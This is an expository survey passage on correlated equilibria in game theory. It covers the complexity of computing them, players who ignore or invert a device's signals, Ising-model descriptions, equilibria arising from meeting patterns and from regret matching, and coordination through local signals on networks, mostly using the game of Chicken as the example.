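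### Where fast methods stop

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left open whether their method covers a variant of polymatrix games in which a player earns the highest payoff among their links instead of the sum. *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) addresses this case. The expected payoff is still easy to calculate. If the player's own action is fixed and the neighbours act independently, the probability that every link's payoff is at most a given amount is the product of the probabilities for the separate links. These products give the distribution of the maximum.

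Even a single correlated equilibrium can be hard to find when one player's permitted strategies depend on what the others do, such as when players share a limited resource. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* shows that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium, or even an approximate coarse one, is PPAD-complete in such games, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. The proof starts from a polymatrix game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find and replaces each player with a left copy and a right copy. The left copies play a zero-sum game against the right copies, and each left copy must use its actions as often as its right copy does. Adding up the equilibrium conditions cancels every term that depends on correlation, which leaves the requirement that the marginals form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

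Extra requirements on the equilibrium can have the same effect. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding constant-expectation equilibria in polymatrix games is hard, even with two actions per player and a fixed margin of error. They also cite a 2026 result on equilibria in which each player could do equally well by ignoring the recommendation and always playing one particular action. The best device for two-player Chicken has this property, since a driver who always goes gets 5 × 2/3 = 10/3, the same as from obeying. Finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard in compactly described games with many players, but takes polynomial time if the game is given as a full payoff table.

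The fast methods also rely on each player having a manageable number of actions. A driver choosing a route through a city may have exponentially many, even if the map is small. In a polytope game, each player chooses a point in a region defined by linear inequalities, and these inequalities can describe such choices compactly. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) proves that finding even an approximate correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is PPAD-complete. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) considers devices that choose among only polynomially many profiles, like the one with 201 above. If the players choose from polytopes and the payoffs are multilinear, finding such a device is PPAD-hard when the permitted error is exponentially small, even with a constant number of players. Under an unproven conjecture about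 PPAD, the problem stays hard even when the permitted error shrinks only polynomially with the size of the game.

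## When players may ignore the signal

A designer can compute a device that no player wants to disobey, but players may also face one that does not suit their game. Suppose that in two-player Chicken, a device tells both drivers to yield half the time, and the rest of the time tells one driver, chosen by a fair coin, to go and the other to yield. If both obeyed, each would average 3.5, more than the 10/3 they would average in the best correlated equilibrium. But a driver told to yield thinks the other is twice as likely to have been told to yield as to go, and so prefers to go.

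The drivers could ignore the device and toss their own coins. *Nash Equilibria in the Response Strategy of Correlated Games* (Correia and Stoof, 2019) studies their other options.

### The response game

In Correia and Stoof's response game, the device is fixed and everyone knows its probabilities. Each player chooses, for each recommendation, a probability of following it. Let y be the probability that the device recommends Yield to both drivers, g the probability that it recommends Go to both, and m the probability of each of the two profiles in which only one driver goes. Driver 1 follows Yield with probability f₁ and Go with probability k₁, and driver 2 does so with probabilities f₂ and k₂. The probability that both end up yielding is

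y f₁f₂ + m f₁(1 − k₂) + m (1 − k₁)f₂ + g (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂).

The probability that both drivers yield is a sum with one term for each pair of recommendations. Each term is the probability of that pair multiplied by the chance that the drivers respond to it by both yielding. For example, if the signal recommends Yield to driver 1 and Go to driver 2, both yield when driver 1 follows the recommendation and driver 2 ignores it. The other three outcomes have similar formulas. A response equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the four probabilities of following, one for each driver and recommendation.

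With the device above, there is an equilibrium in which both drivers always follow Go but follow Yield only three times in four. A driver who receives Yield expects the other to yield with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so yielding and going have the same expected payoff. A driver who receives Go knows the other received Yield and will probably yield, so going is better. Both drivers go with probability 5/32, and each of the other three outcomes has probability 9/32. Each driver averages 2.81, which is less than if both always obeyed but more than the 2.5 from independent coins.

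These outcome probabilities satisfy the obedience conditions, and Correia and Stoof show that the outcome probabilities of every response equilibrium do too. The averaging argument behind the canonical representation also applies here. Letting the drivers disobey therefore cannot raise their total above 6⅔. It only affects which correlated equilibria they can reach from a given device.

### Seven equilibria for Chicken

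Correia and Stoof work out the response equilibria of the snowdrift game, another name for Chicken, for devices that treat the two drivers alike. They find seven kinds in which both drivers respond in the same way. Ignoring the device and playing the mixed Nash equilibrium is always one of them, although Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, found that people in a laboratory played Chicken differently when they received recommendations. With the Chicken payoffs used here, the other six come in pairs:

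| Device | One equilibrium | Its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| y ≤ m and g ≤ m | Always obey | Always do the opposite |
| y > m and yg ≤ m² | Always obey Go; obey Yield with probability (1 + m/y)/2 | Always disobey Go; disobey Yield with that probability |
| g > m and yg ≤ m² | Always obey Yield; obey Go with probability (1 + m/g)/2 | Always disobey Yield; disobey Go with that probability |
| yg > m² | None | None |

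The recommendations are independent when yg = m² and positively correlated when yg > m². Drivers in Chicken want to take different actions, so positively correlated recommendations don't help them if both respond to their recommendations in the same way.

Even a device that tells both drivers to yield or both to go, each half the time, can help if the drivers respond differently. If driver 1 obeys and driver 2 does the opposite, exactly one of them goes, as with a traffic light, and neither gains by changing their own response. Correia and Stoof's seven kinds leave out asymmetric responses like this one.

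For other payoffs, the mirror images no longer occur for exactly the same devices, and ignoring the device can be the best response. In one of Correia and Stoof's examples, each driver gets 1 if both yield. If only one yields, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.2. The traffic light then gives each driver 0.85 on average, while independent randomisation gives 6/7, or about 0.857.

### When disobedience pays better

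Both drivers can do better by doing the opposite of what the signal says than by obeying it. At the worst corner of the Chicken polytope, the device never signals both drivers to yield and gives each of the other three profiles probability 1/3. Obeying it gives each driver a payoff of 2. If both do the opposite, they never crash and get 10/3 each, the most that any correlated equilibrium can give both drivers at once.

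Ray (2002), in *Multiple Equilibrium Problem and Non-Canonical Correlation Devices*, had already examined this difficulty. In Ray's example, two drivers get 6 each if both yield and 0 each if both go. If only one goes, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. A device tells both to go with probability 1/5, and otherwise picks one driver to go. If both drivers obey, each gets 3.6 on average, and if both do the opposite, each gets 4.8. Both ways of playing are equilibria, so someone who wanted the first outcome could get the second.

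Ray's remedy is to send messages that do not name actions. In another version of Chicken, each driver receives one of three messages, and one pair of messages always arrives together, so a driver who receives a message from that pair knows what the other driver received. The messages can still produce the intended pattern of play, but doing the opposite is no longer an equilibrium, because a driver who receives one of the other messages now assigns different probabilities to the other driver's messages and would deviate. Replacing these messages with plain recommendations keeps the intended equilibrium but brings back the unwanted one. The canonical representation therefore does not show what else players might do with a device. Ray's three-message designs fail in some versions of Chicken, including the example with payoffs of 3.6 and 4.8.

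Kar, Ray and Serrano (2005) conclude in *Multiple Equilibria as a Difficulty in Understanding Correlated Distributions* that no set of rules can make certain correlated equilibria of Chicken the only Nash outcome when whoever writes the rules doesn't know the exact payoffs. Their result covers versions of the game in which the total payoff is highest when both players yield, and correlated equilibria that never recommend a crash but give the other three action profiles positive probability.

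The proof uses a necessary condition due to the economist Eric Maskin. If payoffs change but no player newly prefers an alternative to the chosen outcome, the rule must still choose that outcome. Suppose all payoffs except the crash's 0 rise by 0.5, from 0.5, 3.5 and 4.5 to 1, 4 and 5. Crashes become worse relative to the other outcomes, and comparisons between crash-free distributions don't change, so the rule must choose the same distribution as before. But the highest probability of both yielding in a correlated equilibrium rises from 1/5 to 1/3, so a rule that picks the device with the highest total payoff would change its choice. Kar and colleagues find a similar pair of payoff tables for every rule in their class. They note that it may still be possible to come arbitrarily close to the intended distribution.

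### Fields and couplings

Correia and Stoof also describe the outcomes with the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. Each atom in the model has a spin that points up or down. A field favours one direction for every spin, and a coupling between two spins favours either matching or opposing them. For two drivers, let σ be +1 for Yield and −1 for Go. The model makes the probability of an outcome proportional to

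exp(h(σ₁ + σ₂) + Jσ₁σ₂),

where h is the field and J the coupling. A positive h favours yielding and a negative J favours different actions. Solving for the two parameters gives

h = ¼ ln(y/g) and J = ¼ ln(yg/m²).

The sign of J is thus the sign of the correlation between the drivers' actions, and J = 0 means that they are independent.

Take a device that recommends "both go" with probability 0.1 and each of the other three profiles with probability 0.3. Its field is ¼ ln 3, or 0.275, and its coupling is ¼ ln(1/3), or −0.275. It is a correlated equilibrium, because each profile in which one driver goes is at least as likely as "both yield" and "both go". Each driver gets 0.3 × (4 + 1 + 5) = 3 on average, as with the traffic light, although the drivers crash one time in ten. The same formulas apply to the other devices:

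| Outcome probabilities | Both yield | Each with one goer | Both go | Field | Coupling | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Partly obeyed device from above | 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.156 | 0.147 | −0.147 | 2.81 |
| Device with 0.1 on "both go", obeyed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.275 | −0.275 | 3 |
| Same device, both do the opposite | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.275 | −0.275 | 2.2 |
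| Best private device | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | +∞ | −∞ | 3.33 |

In these terms, the obedience conditions for Chicken reduce to J ≤ −|h|, so the coupling towards different actions must be at least as strong as the field. If both drivers do the opposite of what they are told, the field changes sign but the coupling does not, so the condition still holds. Obeying and doing the opposite are therefore equilibria for the same devices. Other payoffs add constants to the condition, which breaks this symmetry.

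However, the fit explains nothing about the drivers. A device that treats both alike has two free probabilities, and the model has two parameters, so the model fits any such device whose probabilities are all positive. With a separate field for each driver, the model fits any two-player distribution with positive probabilities. The fitted values also don't depend on the payoffs, which we need only to check whether a driver would disobey the signal.

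### Three players with different tastes

Correia, Leestmaker and Stoof (2025), in *Ising Model for Asymmetric Games on Networks*, extend the response game to the battle of the sexes. With the concert payoffs used earlier, suppose a device sends both friends to Bach with probability 1/5 and otherwise sends them to different concerts, with probability 2/5 for each of the two possible splits. If both obey, they are apart 80% of the time. If one obeys and the other does the opposite, they meet 80% of the time and each expects 1.2, compared with 2/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. Neither friend cares which of them disobeys, but if both do, they are apart 80% of the time again, so they still have to coordinate on who disobeys.

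The three-player networks have one Bach lover and two Stravinsky lovers. The players form a line with the Bach lover in the middle, a line with the Bach lover at one end, or a triangle. Two linked Stravinsky lovers play a coordination game in which both prefer Stravinsky. Three players with two actions each have eight action profiles, so a distribution over them has seven free probabilities. Correia and colleagues match these with seven parameters, made up of three fields, three couplings and one three-way term that depends on all three actions. They include a coupling between the two ends of a line, even though those players are not linked, because a device can still correlate their actions.

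Because seven parameters are too many to map in full, Correia and colleagues use one coupling for pairs with different tastes and another for the pair with the same taste, and make the two tastes' fields equal and opposite. They consider only responses in which each player always obeys the signal or always does the opposite. If everyone does the opposite, the fields and the three-way term change sign while the couplings stay the same. If only the Bach lover does the opposite, the couplings between the Bach lover and the others change sign, while the coupling between the two Stravinsky lovers stays the same.

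Unlinked players keep a correlation proportional to the one in the device's recommendations. The covariance of two players' actions is the probability that both choose Bach minus the product of their separate probabilities of doing so. If a player follows one recommendation with probability f and the other with probability k, the covariance of that player's action with anyone else's is multiplied by f + k − 1. For the two ends of a line, which are not linked, the final covariance is the device's covariance times one such factor for each end. Each factor lies between −1 and 1, so responses can weaken or reverse the correlation between two players, linked or not, but cannot strengthen it or create one that the device lacks.

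The links determine which responses are equilibria. Suppose the couplings draw the Bach lover towards each Stravinsky lover but push the two Stravinsky lovers apart. Correia and colleagues found that everyone can obey such a device in equilibrium only on the line with the Bach lover in the middle, where the two Stravinsky lovers are not linked and don't care whether they match. In the other two networks they are linked and want to go to the same concert.

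The networks differ less when the fields are strong. If all three couplings equal J and the Bach lover's field is B, players obey the signal on any of the three networks only if J exceeds roughly B + ¼ ln s for large positive B, or −B − ¼ ln s for large negative B. The ratio s is the payoff from meeting at the less preferred concert divided by the payoff from meeting at the favourite, and equals 1/2 in this example. Strong opposite fields pull players with different tastes towards different concerts, and the coupling has to overcome that pull. When the fields and couplings are weak, the three-way term and the shape of the network matter more.

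Correia and colleagues also report that fully independent play appears only on the line with the Bach lover in the middle, but this result depends on their assumption of equal and opposite fields. On the triangle, the players are in a Nash equilibrium when the Bach lover always chooses Bach and each Stravinsky lover independently chooses Bach with probability 1/3. Each player then expects a payoff of 4/3 from either concert. The paper's analysis leaves this case out because the Bach lover needs a far stronger field than the others.

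### From fitted to predicted correlations

On larger networks, an Ising model with only fields and link couplings can be wrong. On a ring of ten players, this Markov network has 20 parameters, while a general distribution over the players' choices has 1,023 free probabilities, so the model cannot represent most distributions. Correia and colleagues compared the model with simulations of two such rings, in which players repeatedly adjusted their choices towards the best reply to the previous round. They set the fields from the mixed Nash equilibrium and tried three couplings. The simulations mostly resembled the model with the strongest coupling, but they were noisy, and the ring on which tastes alternated showed no clear trend. Correia and colleagues conclude that the correlations need a more detailed model. In a thesis on the same approach, *Correlated games on simple networks*, Leestmaker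 (2019) warned of "serious complications" that may limit its use for networks.

The model can also be derived from the payoffs instead of fitted to the outcomes. *Asymmetric games on networks* (Zimmaro, Galam and Javarone, 2024) assumes that players revise their actions one at a time, after seeing what their neighbours are doing. The odds of choosing one action over the other are e^(RΔ), where Δ is the difference in payoff and R measures how strongly players respond to it. In the battle of the sexes and many other games, play settles into an Ising distribution whose field and coupling follow from the payoffs and R. For a large population split evenly between the two tastes, with s = 0.6, the model predicts that each group leans towards its own favourite when R is low, and that most people end up at the same concert, which could be either one, when R is high enough. In simulations on networks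 with 30 neighbours per player, however, the population came close to agreement in some cases where the theory predicted a split.

For Chicken, the formulas of Zimmaro and colleagues give a field of 0 and a coupling of −R/2 on every link. With two drivers and R = 1, each driver picks the better reply 73% of the time and averages 2.73. The result is a correlated equilibrium for any R and on any network. Because the field is 0, swapping everyone's actions leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a player's neighbours are as likely to lean towards going as towards yielding. The player yields more often when the neighbours lean towards going and goes more often when they lean towards yielding, which is enough to satisfy the obedience conditions. The players' actions are correlated because they watch what their neighbours do, without any device sending them a signal.

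## Correlation without a signalling device

Players' actions can also become correlated because some people meet more often than others, or because players remember the same past rounds. Both lead to correlated equilibria without needing a signal from a source such as a traffic light or a local leader.

### Who meets whom

Economists often interpret a Nash equilibrium as describing large populations whose members meet at random. Suppose half the drivers on each street always yield and the other half always go, and each driver is equally likely to meet any driver from the other street. Nobody randomises, but each driver faces an even mixture of opponents, as in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, so nobody gains by changing.

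Most people do not meet everyone equally often. Mailath, Samuelson and Shaked (1995), in *Correlated Equilibria and Local Interactions*, work out what happens when meetings follow a fixed pattern. Their model has a population of agents for each role in the game, and each agent always takes the same action. A meeting brings together one agent for each role, and some groups of agents meet often while others never do. The agents are in an equilibrium with local interactions if each agent's action is a best reply to the actions of the agents they meet, weighted by how often they meet. Let m(k) be the share of all meetings that bring together group k. For every agent in role i and every alternative action bᵢ, the condition is

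Σ m(k) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

The sum runs over the groups that include the agent, aᵢ is the agent's own action, and a₋ᵢ lists the actions of the others in the group. The condition is an obedience condition with an agent in place of a recommendation. Mailath and colleagues prove that these equilibria produce exactly the correlated equilibria of the underlying game.

One half of the proof starts from an equilibrium with local interactions and counts how often each action profile occurs across all meetings. Adding up the best-reply conditions of all the agents in a role who take the same action gives the obedience condition for that action. Suppose one yielding driver meets yielders in 30% of meetings and another does in 50%. Yielding is a best reply for both because neither meets yielders more than half the time. It is also a best reply to the pooled mixture, in which the share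 of yielders is between 30% and 50%.

The other half starts from a correlated equilibrium and constructs a pattern of meetings, with one agent for each action in each role. Each group meets as often as the device would recommend that group's action profile, so each agent's condition is the obedience condition for their action. This shows only that some pattern of meetings works, and others with the same overall frequencies may fail. If one yielding driver met yielders 40% of the time and another 60%, their combined meetings could still satisfy the obedience condition, but the second driver would rather go.

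For Chicken, Mailath and colleagues give a pattern that reproduces the best private device, with two agents on each street. Each cell gives the share of all meetings between that pair:

| | Agent 2a (yields) | Agent 2b (goes) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1a (yields)** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Agent 1b (goes)** | 1/3 | 0 |

The two agents who go never meet each other. Agent 1a meets a yielder half the time and gets 2.5 per meeting on average, while agent 1b always meets a yielder and gets 5.

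An agent's position in this pattern serves as a signal. Agent 1a faces the same odds as a driver who receives Yield from the device, and agent 1b faces the same odds as a driver who receives Go. Neither needs to know anything about the other agents' positions.

Agents can change their action but not their mix of opponents. Agent 1a would rather be in 1b's position and meet only yielders, just as a driver who receives Yield would rather have received Go. But if 1a starts going, they still meet 2b half the time. A device makes a new draw each time, so every driver averages 10/3 in the long run, whereas with fixed positions the same agents get 2.5 in every period while the others get 5.

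### The same pattern on a ring

A second table by Mailath and colleagues spreads the meetings over three agents on each street:

| | 2a (yields) | 2b (yields) | 2c (goes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1a (yields)** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **1b (yields)** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| **1c (goes)** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

Each agent meets two others equally often, so the six agents form a ring, in the order 1a, 2a, 1c, 2b, 1b, 2c. Around the ring, two agents yield and one goes, and the pattern then repeats. This is a Nash equilibrium of Chicken on a ring of six, in fixed actions. Each agent who goes has two yielding neighbours, and each agent who yields has one neighbour of each kind. The average payoff is 10/3 per player per link, the most that any device can achieve on any network. This pattern does not fit a ring of four, so players there need private signals to average more than 6 each over their two links.

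The theorem also explains why the limit for every network equals the best payoff in two-player Chicken. Mailath and colleagues show that if all agents come from one population and do not know which role they are filling, their equilibria correspond to the correlated equilibria that treat both players alike. This applies to any network on which neighbours play Chicken with fixed actions, with each link counting as one meeting. The players' actions, pooled over all links, therefore form a correlated equilibrium of the two-player game, whose average payoff cannot exceed 10/3.

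The pattern of meetings does not determine which equilibrium the agents play. The same ring of six has at least three kinds of Nash equilibrium in fixed actions:

| Actions around the ring | Links where both yield | Links where one goes | Links where both go | Average payoff per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, Yield, Go, repeated | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Yield, Go, repeated | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Yield, Go, Go, repeated | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

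In the last pattern, each agent who goes has one neighbour who goes and one who yields, and gets the same payoff from either action. Each agent who yields has two neighbours who go, and so prefers to yield. The result matches the worst corner of the Chicken polytope.

In coordination games, meetings can also replace a public coin. If one pair of friends always meets at the Bach concert and another always meets at the Stravinsky concert, then half of all meetings are at each, as with a fair coin. But because neither pair ever changes concert, the same friend in each pair always gets their preferred one, while a fair coin would give each friend their preference half the time.

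In the earlier paper *Correlated Equilibria as Network Equilibria*, Mailath, Samuelson and Shaked (1993) let players choose whom they meet and found that play settles on a correlated equilibrium that depends on how players form links.

### Regret matching

Players who meet the same opponents repeatedly can also use their memory of past rounds. Hart and Mas-Colell call their procedure regret matching. Suppose a player took action j in the last round. For each other action k, the player works out how much higher their average payoff would have been if they had played k every time they played j:

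D(j, k) = (1/t) × Σ [u(k, others' actions) − u(j, others' actions)].

Here t is the number of rounds so far, and the sum covers only the rounds in which the player took j. If D(j, k) is positive, it is the player's regret for not having played k. In the next round, the player switches to k with probability D(j, k)/μ, and otherwise repeats j. The constant μ must be large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating j. Any μ greater than the number of alternative actions times the largest difference that a player's own choice can make to their payoff in one round is sufficient. In Chicken, this difference is 1 and there is one alternative, so any μ above 1 will do.

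The following run uses μ = 2 and starts with both drivers yielding:

| Round | First driver | Second driver | Regret of first, second driver | Chance that each switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yield | Yield | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 2 | Go | Go | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 3 | Go | Yield | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | Go | Yield | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In round 1, each driver would have got 5 instead of 4 by going, so each has a regret of 1 and switches with probability 1/2. In this run both switch, and they crash in round 2. Each would have got 1 instead of 0 by yielding. Dividing this gain by the two rounds gives a regret of 1/2, so each now switches with probability 1/4.

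Suppose only the second driver switches. The first driver has now gone in rounds 2 and 3. Yielding instead would have gained 1 in round 2 and lost 1 in round 3, so the first driver has no regret. The second driver has yielded in rounds 1 and 3, and going instead would have gained 1 in round 1 and lost 1 in round 3. Neither has a reason to switch, and each further round makes their current actions look better, so the first driver goes and the second yields from then on. The first 100 rounds include one in which both yield, one crash, and 98 in which only the first driver goes.

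If only one driver had switched after round 1, which happens half the time, play would have settled at once with that driver going. Each driver is equally likely to be the one who switches. In such runs, the drivers' actions are perfectly opposed from round 2 onwards, although each driver tossed their own coin. Both saw how the coins fell, and this shared history coordinated them as a traffic light would. Hart and Mas-Colell call such a history a natural coordination device, and give it as one reason not to expect players who learn this way to end up acting independently.

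### Why the record approaches equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell's main theorem is that if every player uses regret matching, the record of play converges with probability one to the set of correlated equilibria. The record is the share of past rounds in which each action profile occurred.

The link between regret and equilibrium is direct. Grouping the rounds by action profile turns D(j, k) into

Σ z(j, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(k, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(j, a₋ᵢ)],

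where z is the record. This is the left-hand side of an obedience condition with the sign reversed and the record in place of the device's probabilities. The record is therefore a correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has any regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, describes a mediator who picks a past round at random and privately recommends to each player what they did in that round. Nobody wants to disobey this mediator if nobody regrets how they have played.

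Regrets shrink because a player can choose probabilities that stop them from building up. Let A be a driver's total regret for yielding instead of going, summed over rounds instead of averaged, and let B be the total regret for going instead of yielding. Suppose the driver yields with probability q in the next round, and let g be the gain from going, which is 1 if the other driver yields and −1 if the other goes. Yielding adds g to the first total, and going subtracts g from the second. The expected change in A² + B² is then at most

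2g × [qA − (1 − q)B] + 1.

If the driver chooses q so that qA = (1 − q)B, the first term is zero whatever the other driver does. After t rounds, A² + B² is therefore at most t on average, so the average regrets shrink at least as fast as 1/√t. After 10,000 rounds, they are typically no more than 0.01. In Hart and Schmeidler's existence proof, the proposer uses the same balance to break even.

In plain regret matching, a driver switches with probabilities proportional to regret, without calculating q. Late in the game, regrets change slowly because one more round hardly affects an average over thousands, so over a long block of rounds the driver's switching comes close to the same balance. Hart and Mas-Colell's proof follows this idea, but it needs every player to use the procedure, or at least behave in a similarly simple way. An opponent who knew the rule could keep a player's regrets positive,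 whereas the version with exact balancing protects a player against any opponent.

The chance of repeating the last action is essential. Suppose two players in the pure coordination game start with A and B, and each always switches when the other action looks better. They both switch, mismatch again, and keep swapping forever. Each mismatch then occurs half the time, and this distribution is not a correlated equilibrium. If each player has some chance of repeating the last action, sooner or later only one of them switches, and they match.

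The record of play can converge even if play never settles down. In Hartline's example, two players of rock, paper, scissors, for whom a match is very bad, take turns choosing the best reply to the other's last action. They cycle forever, in a fixed order, through the six profiles without a match. The record converges to an even mixture of the six, which is the same distribution as Moulin and Vial's device for this kind of game.

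*Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) reports a similar gap in simulations of regret matching in matching pennies. Averages over all rounds approached the game's only equilibrium, but averages over the latest 200 rounds often stayed away from it for long stretches.

### Calibrated forecasts

Players can also forecast what the others will do. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, prove that if each of two players makes calibrated forecasts of the other's actions and plays a best reply to them, the record of their play converges to the set of correlated equilibria.

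The proof uses the same averaging as the argument about local interactions. Whenever a player goes, going is a best reply to their forecast, so it is also a best reply to the average of their forecasts over all the rounds in which they go. Calibration means that this average matches the other player's actual frequencies of play in those rounds, so the obedience condition for Go holds.

The theorem requires each player to break ties between equally good actions in a fixed way. Suppose both players in matching pennies always forecast a 50% chance of heads. Either side is then a best reply, so both could show tails in odd rounds and heads in even rounds. Their forecasts are calibrated, since each side appears half the time, but their coins always match and the same player wins every round.

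No deterministic forecasting method is calibrated against every possible sequence of actions. Foster and Vohra show that a player using a randomised method can be calibrated whatever the other player does, with a probability that approaches one as the number of rounds grows. With more than two players, each must forecast the others' joint actions, because separate forecasts would miss any correlation between those actions.

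### When players see only part of the network

Regret matching requires players to know their own payoffs and the others' past actions, but not the others' payoffs. In a graphical game, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and their neighbours' actions, so each player can calculate every regret by watching only the neighbours. Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem therefore applies unchanged. On a ring of 100 players, each watches two others, and the empirical distribution of all 100 players' joint actions still approaches the set of correlated equilibria of the whole game.

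The speed at which regrets shrink need not depend on the size of the network. In Chicken on a ring, a player's choice changes their payoff by at most 2 per round, so with exact balancing, average regrets after t rounds are typically no more than 2/√t. After 40,000 rounds they are about 0.01 or less, whether the ring has ten players or a million. A device that picks one of those rounds at random is then an approximate correlated equilibrium.

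The problem is harder if payoffs also depend on people the player cannot see, as when traffic elsewhere in the city slows everyone down. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (Krishnamurthy, Gharehshiran and Hamdi, 2014) treats this case by assuming that the payoff is the sum of a local part, which depends on the neighbours, and a global part, which depends on everyone else. Players know how the local part is calculated and see their total payoff, so they can find the global part by subtraction. They can calculate local regrets in the usual way, but have to estimate global regrets because they do not know what the global part would have been if they had acted differently.

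Players estimate the payoff they would have received from the other action by using the rounds in which they did take it. Suppose a player chose Yield with probability 0.8 and Go with probability 0.2, and happened to go. The global payoff from that round then counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times in the estimate of the payoff from going in rounds when the player yielded. The extra weight makes up for how seldom the player goes, so the estimate is right on average.

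This method fails if the player almost never takes one of the actions, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues have every player choose at random a small part of the time. If every player follows the rule, the record approaches a set of approximate correlated equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. The less the players experiment, the smaller ε can be. A player with no neighbours learns only from their own payoffs, which is the setting of Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. Even players who do not know how many others there are can learn this way.

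Krishnamurthy and colleagues also let players pool what they have learned, in groups whose members know they share a payoff function. Each member replaces their regrets with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours', then continues regret matching. If they can all see everyone's actions, the record of play converges to the exact set of correlated equilibria.

In *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy (2015) give a method for players who see only their own payoffs but share regrets with their neighbours. They tested the method on a game with three players and two actions each, in which players 1 and 2 had matching payoffs and shared their regrets. On average over 100 runs, the players approached the set of correlated equilibria faster than they did without sharing, especially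 in the early rounds. The game was very small, and the theory gives no rate of convergence for this method.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

Under regret matching, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, but it can keep moving around the set without settling at one point, as Krishnamurthy and colleagues note. Hart and Mas-Colell add that if the record enters the set and stays there, all regrets are zero, so the players repeat one profile forever and the record converges to a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the record keeps leaving the set, though by ever smaller distances. It can never settle at a point strictly inside the set, where every obedience condition holds with a margin.

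Stronger convergence results hold for some games. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, the marginals of any correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, so each player's own frequencies of play approach the Nash equilibria. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) studies a smoothed form of regret matching used by populations playing on a network. In weighted zero-sum games, play converges to a single quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. In weighted potential games, where one function tracks every player's incentives, play converges to a connected set of such equilibria.

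Other natural ways of adjusting can fail to lead to correlated equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution, an action spreads if it earns more than the average. Viossat (2006), in *The replicator dynamics does not lead to correlated equilibria*, adds a fourth action to rock, paper, scissors and shows that evolution can eliminate every action played in any correlated equilibrium.

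Learning does not favour equilibria with high payoffs. In the worked example of Chicken, regret matching settles on the same driver going every time, with payoffs of 5 and 1. The total of 6 is below the 6⅔ from the best private signalling device, and the drivers never take turns as they would at a traffic light. Calibrated forecasts can also lead to poor equilibria. Foster and Vohra prove that in almost every game, such forecasts can lead to any correlated equilibrium, including, in Chicken, the one in which the drivers crash a third of the time.

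## Signals that reach only part of the network

A single public coin flip can coordinate a network of any size if everyone sees it. In a large population, there may be no way to send everyone the same signal, and different regions may then settle on different actions. Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026) ask how often neighbours can choose the same action when signals travel at most r links. They find that a large r makes mismatches rare on some networks and hardly helps on others, depending on the network's shape.

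### A game with local messages

The players choose A or B in a pure coordination game with all their neighbours. Before they act, they send one round of messages, which reach players at most r links away. Messages can be public within that range or private to chosen recipients. Because the signals come from the players, who could lie or stay silent, this model does involve communication. Hutchcroft and colleagues use the single round to represent a longer process in which news passes from neighbour to neighbour.

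They also define a version without messages, called an r-local correlated equilibrium. It is a correlated equilibrium in which any two groups of players more than 2r links apart act independently of each other. The definition does not specify where the correlation comes from. The distance 2r matches the message game. With r = 2, two players four links apart can both hear from the player halfway between them, but two players five links apart have no source in common.

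Hutchcroft and colleagues rule out a custom of always playing A by requiring action symmetry, which means that swapping A and B everywhere in the players' strategies leaves the strategies unchanged. Each player then plays A exactly half the time. This describes a population with no custom yet, so any agreement has to come from the signals. Action symmetry also makes perfect coordination impossible on a large connected network, because two players more than 2r links apart match only half the time.

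The inefficiency, a measure of failure to coordinate, is twice the share of links whose two players choose different actions. It is 0 if all neighbours match and 1 if everyone tosses their own coin. It also equals one minus the average correlation between neighbours.

### Leaders on a line and a grid

Suppose the players stand in a long line, r = 2, and the line is divided into communities of five, each led by its middle player. The leader tosses a fair coin and privately tells the other four the result, and all five play it. Four of every five links lie inside a community, where neighbours always match. The fifth joins two communities that follow different coins, so its players mismatch half the time. On average, one link in ten is therefore mismatched, and the inefficiency is 1/5.

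No player gains by deviating. A player at the edge of a community who obeys is sure to match the neighbour inside it and has an even chance of matching the one outside, which gives 1.5 matches on average, compared with 0.5 for disobeying. A leader who played something other than the announced action would only mismatch their own followers. Hutchcroft and colleagues call this a leader equilibrium.

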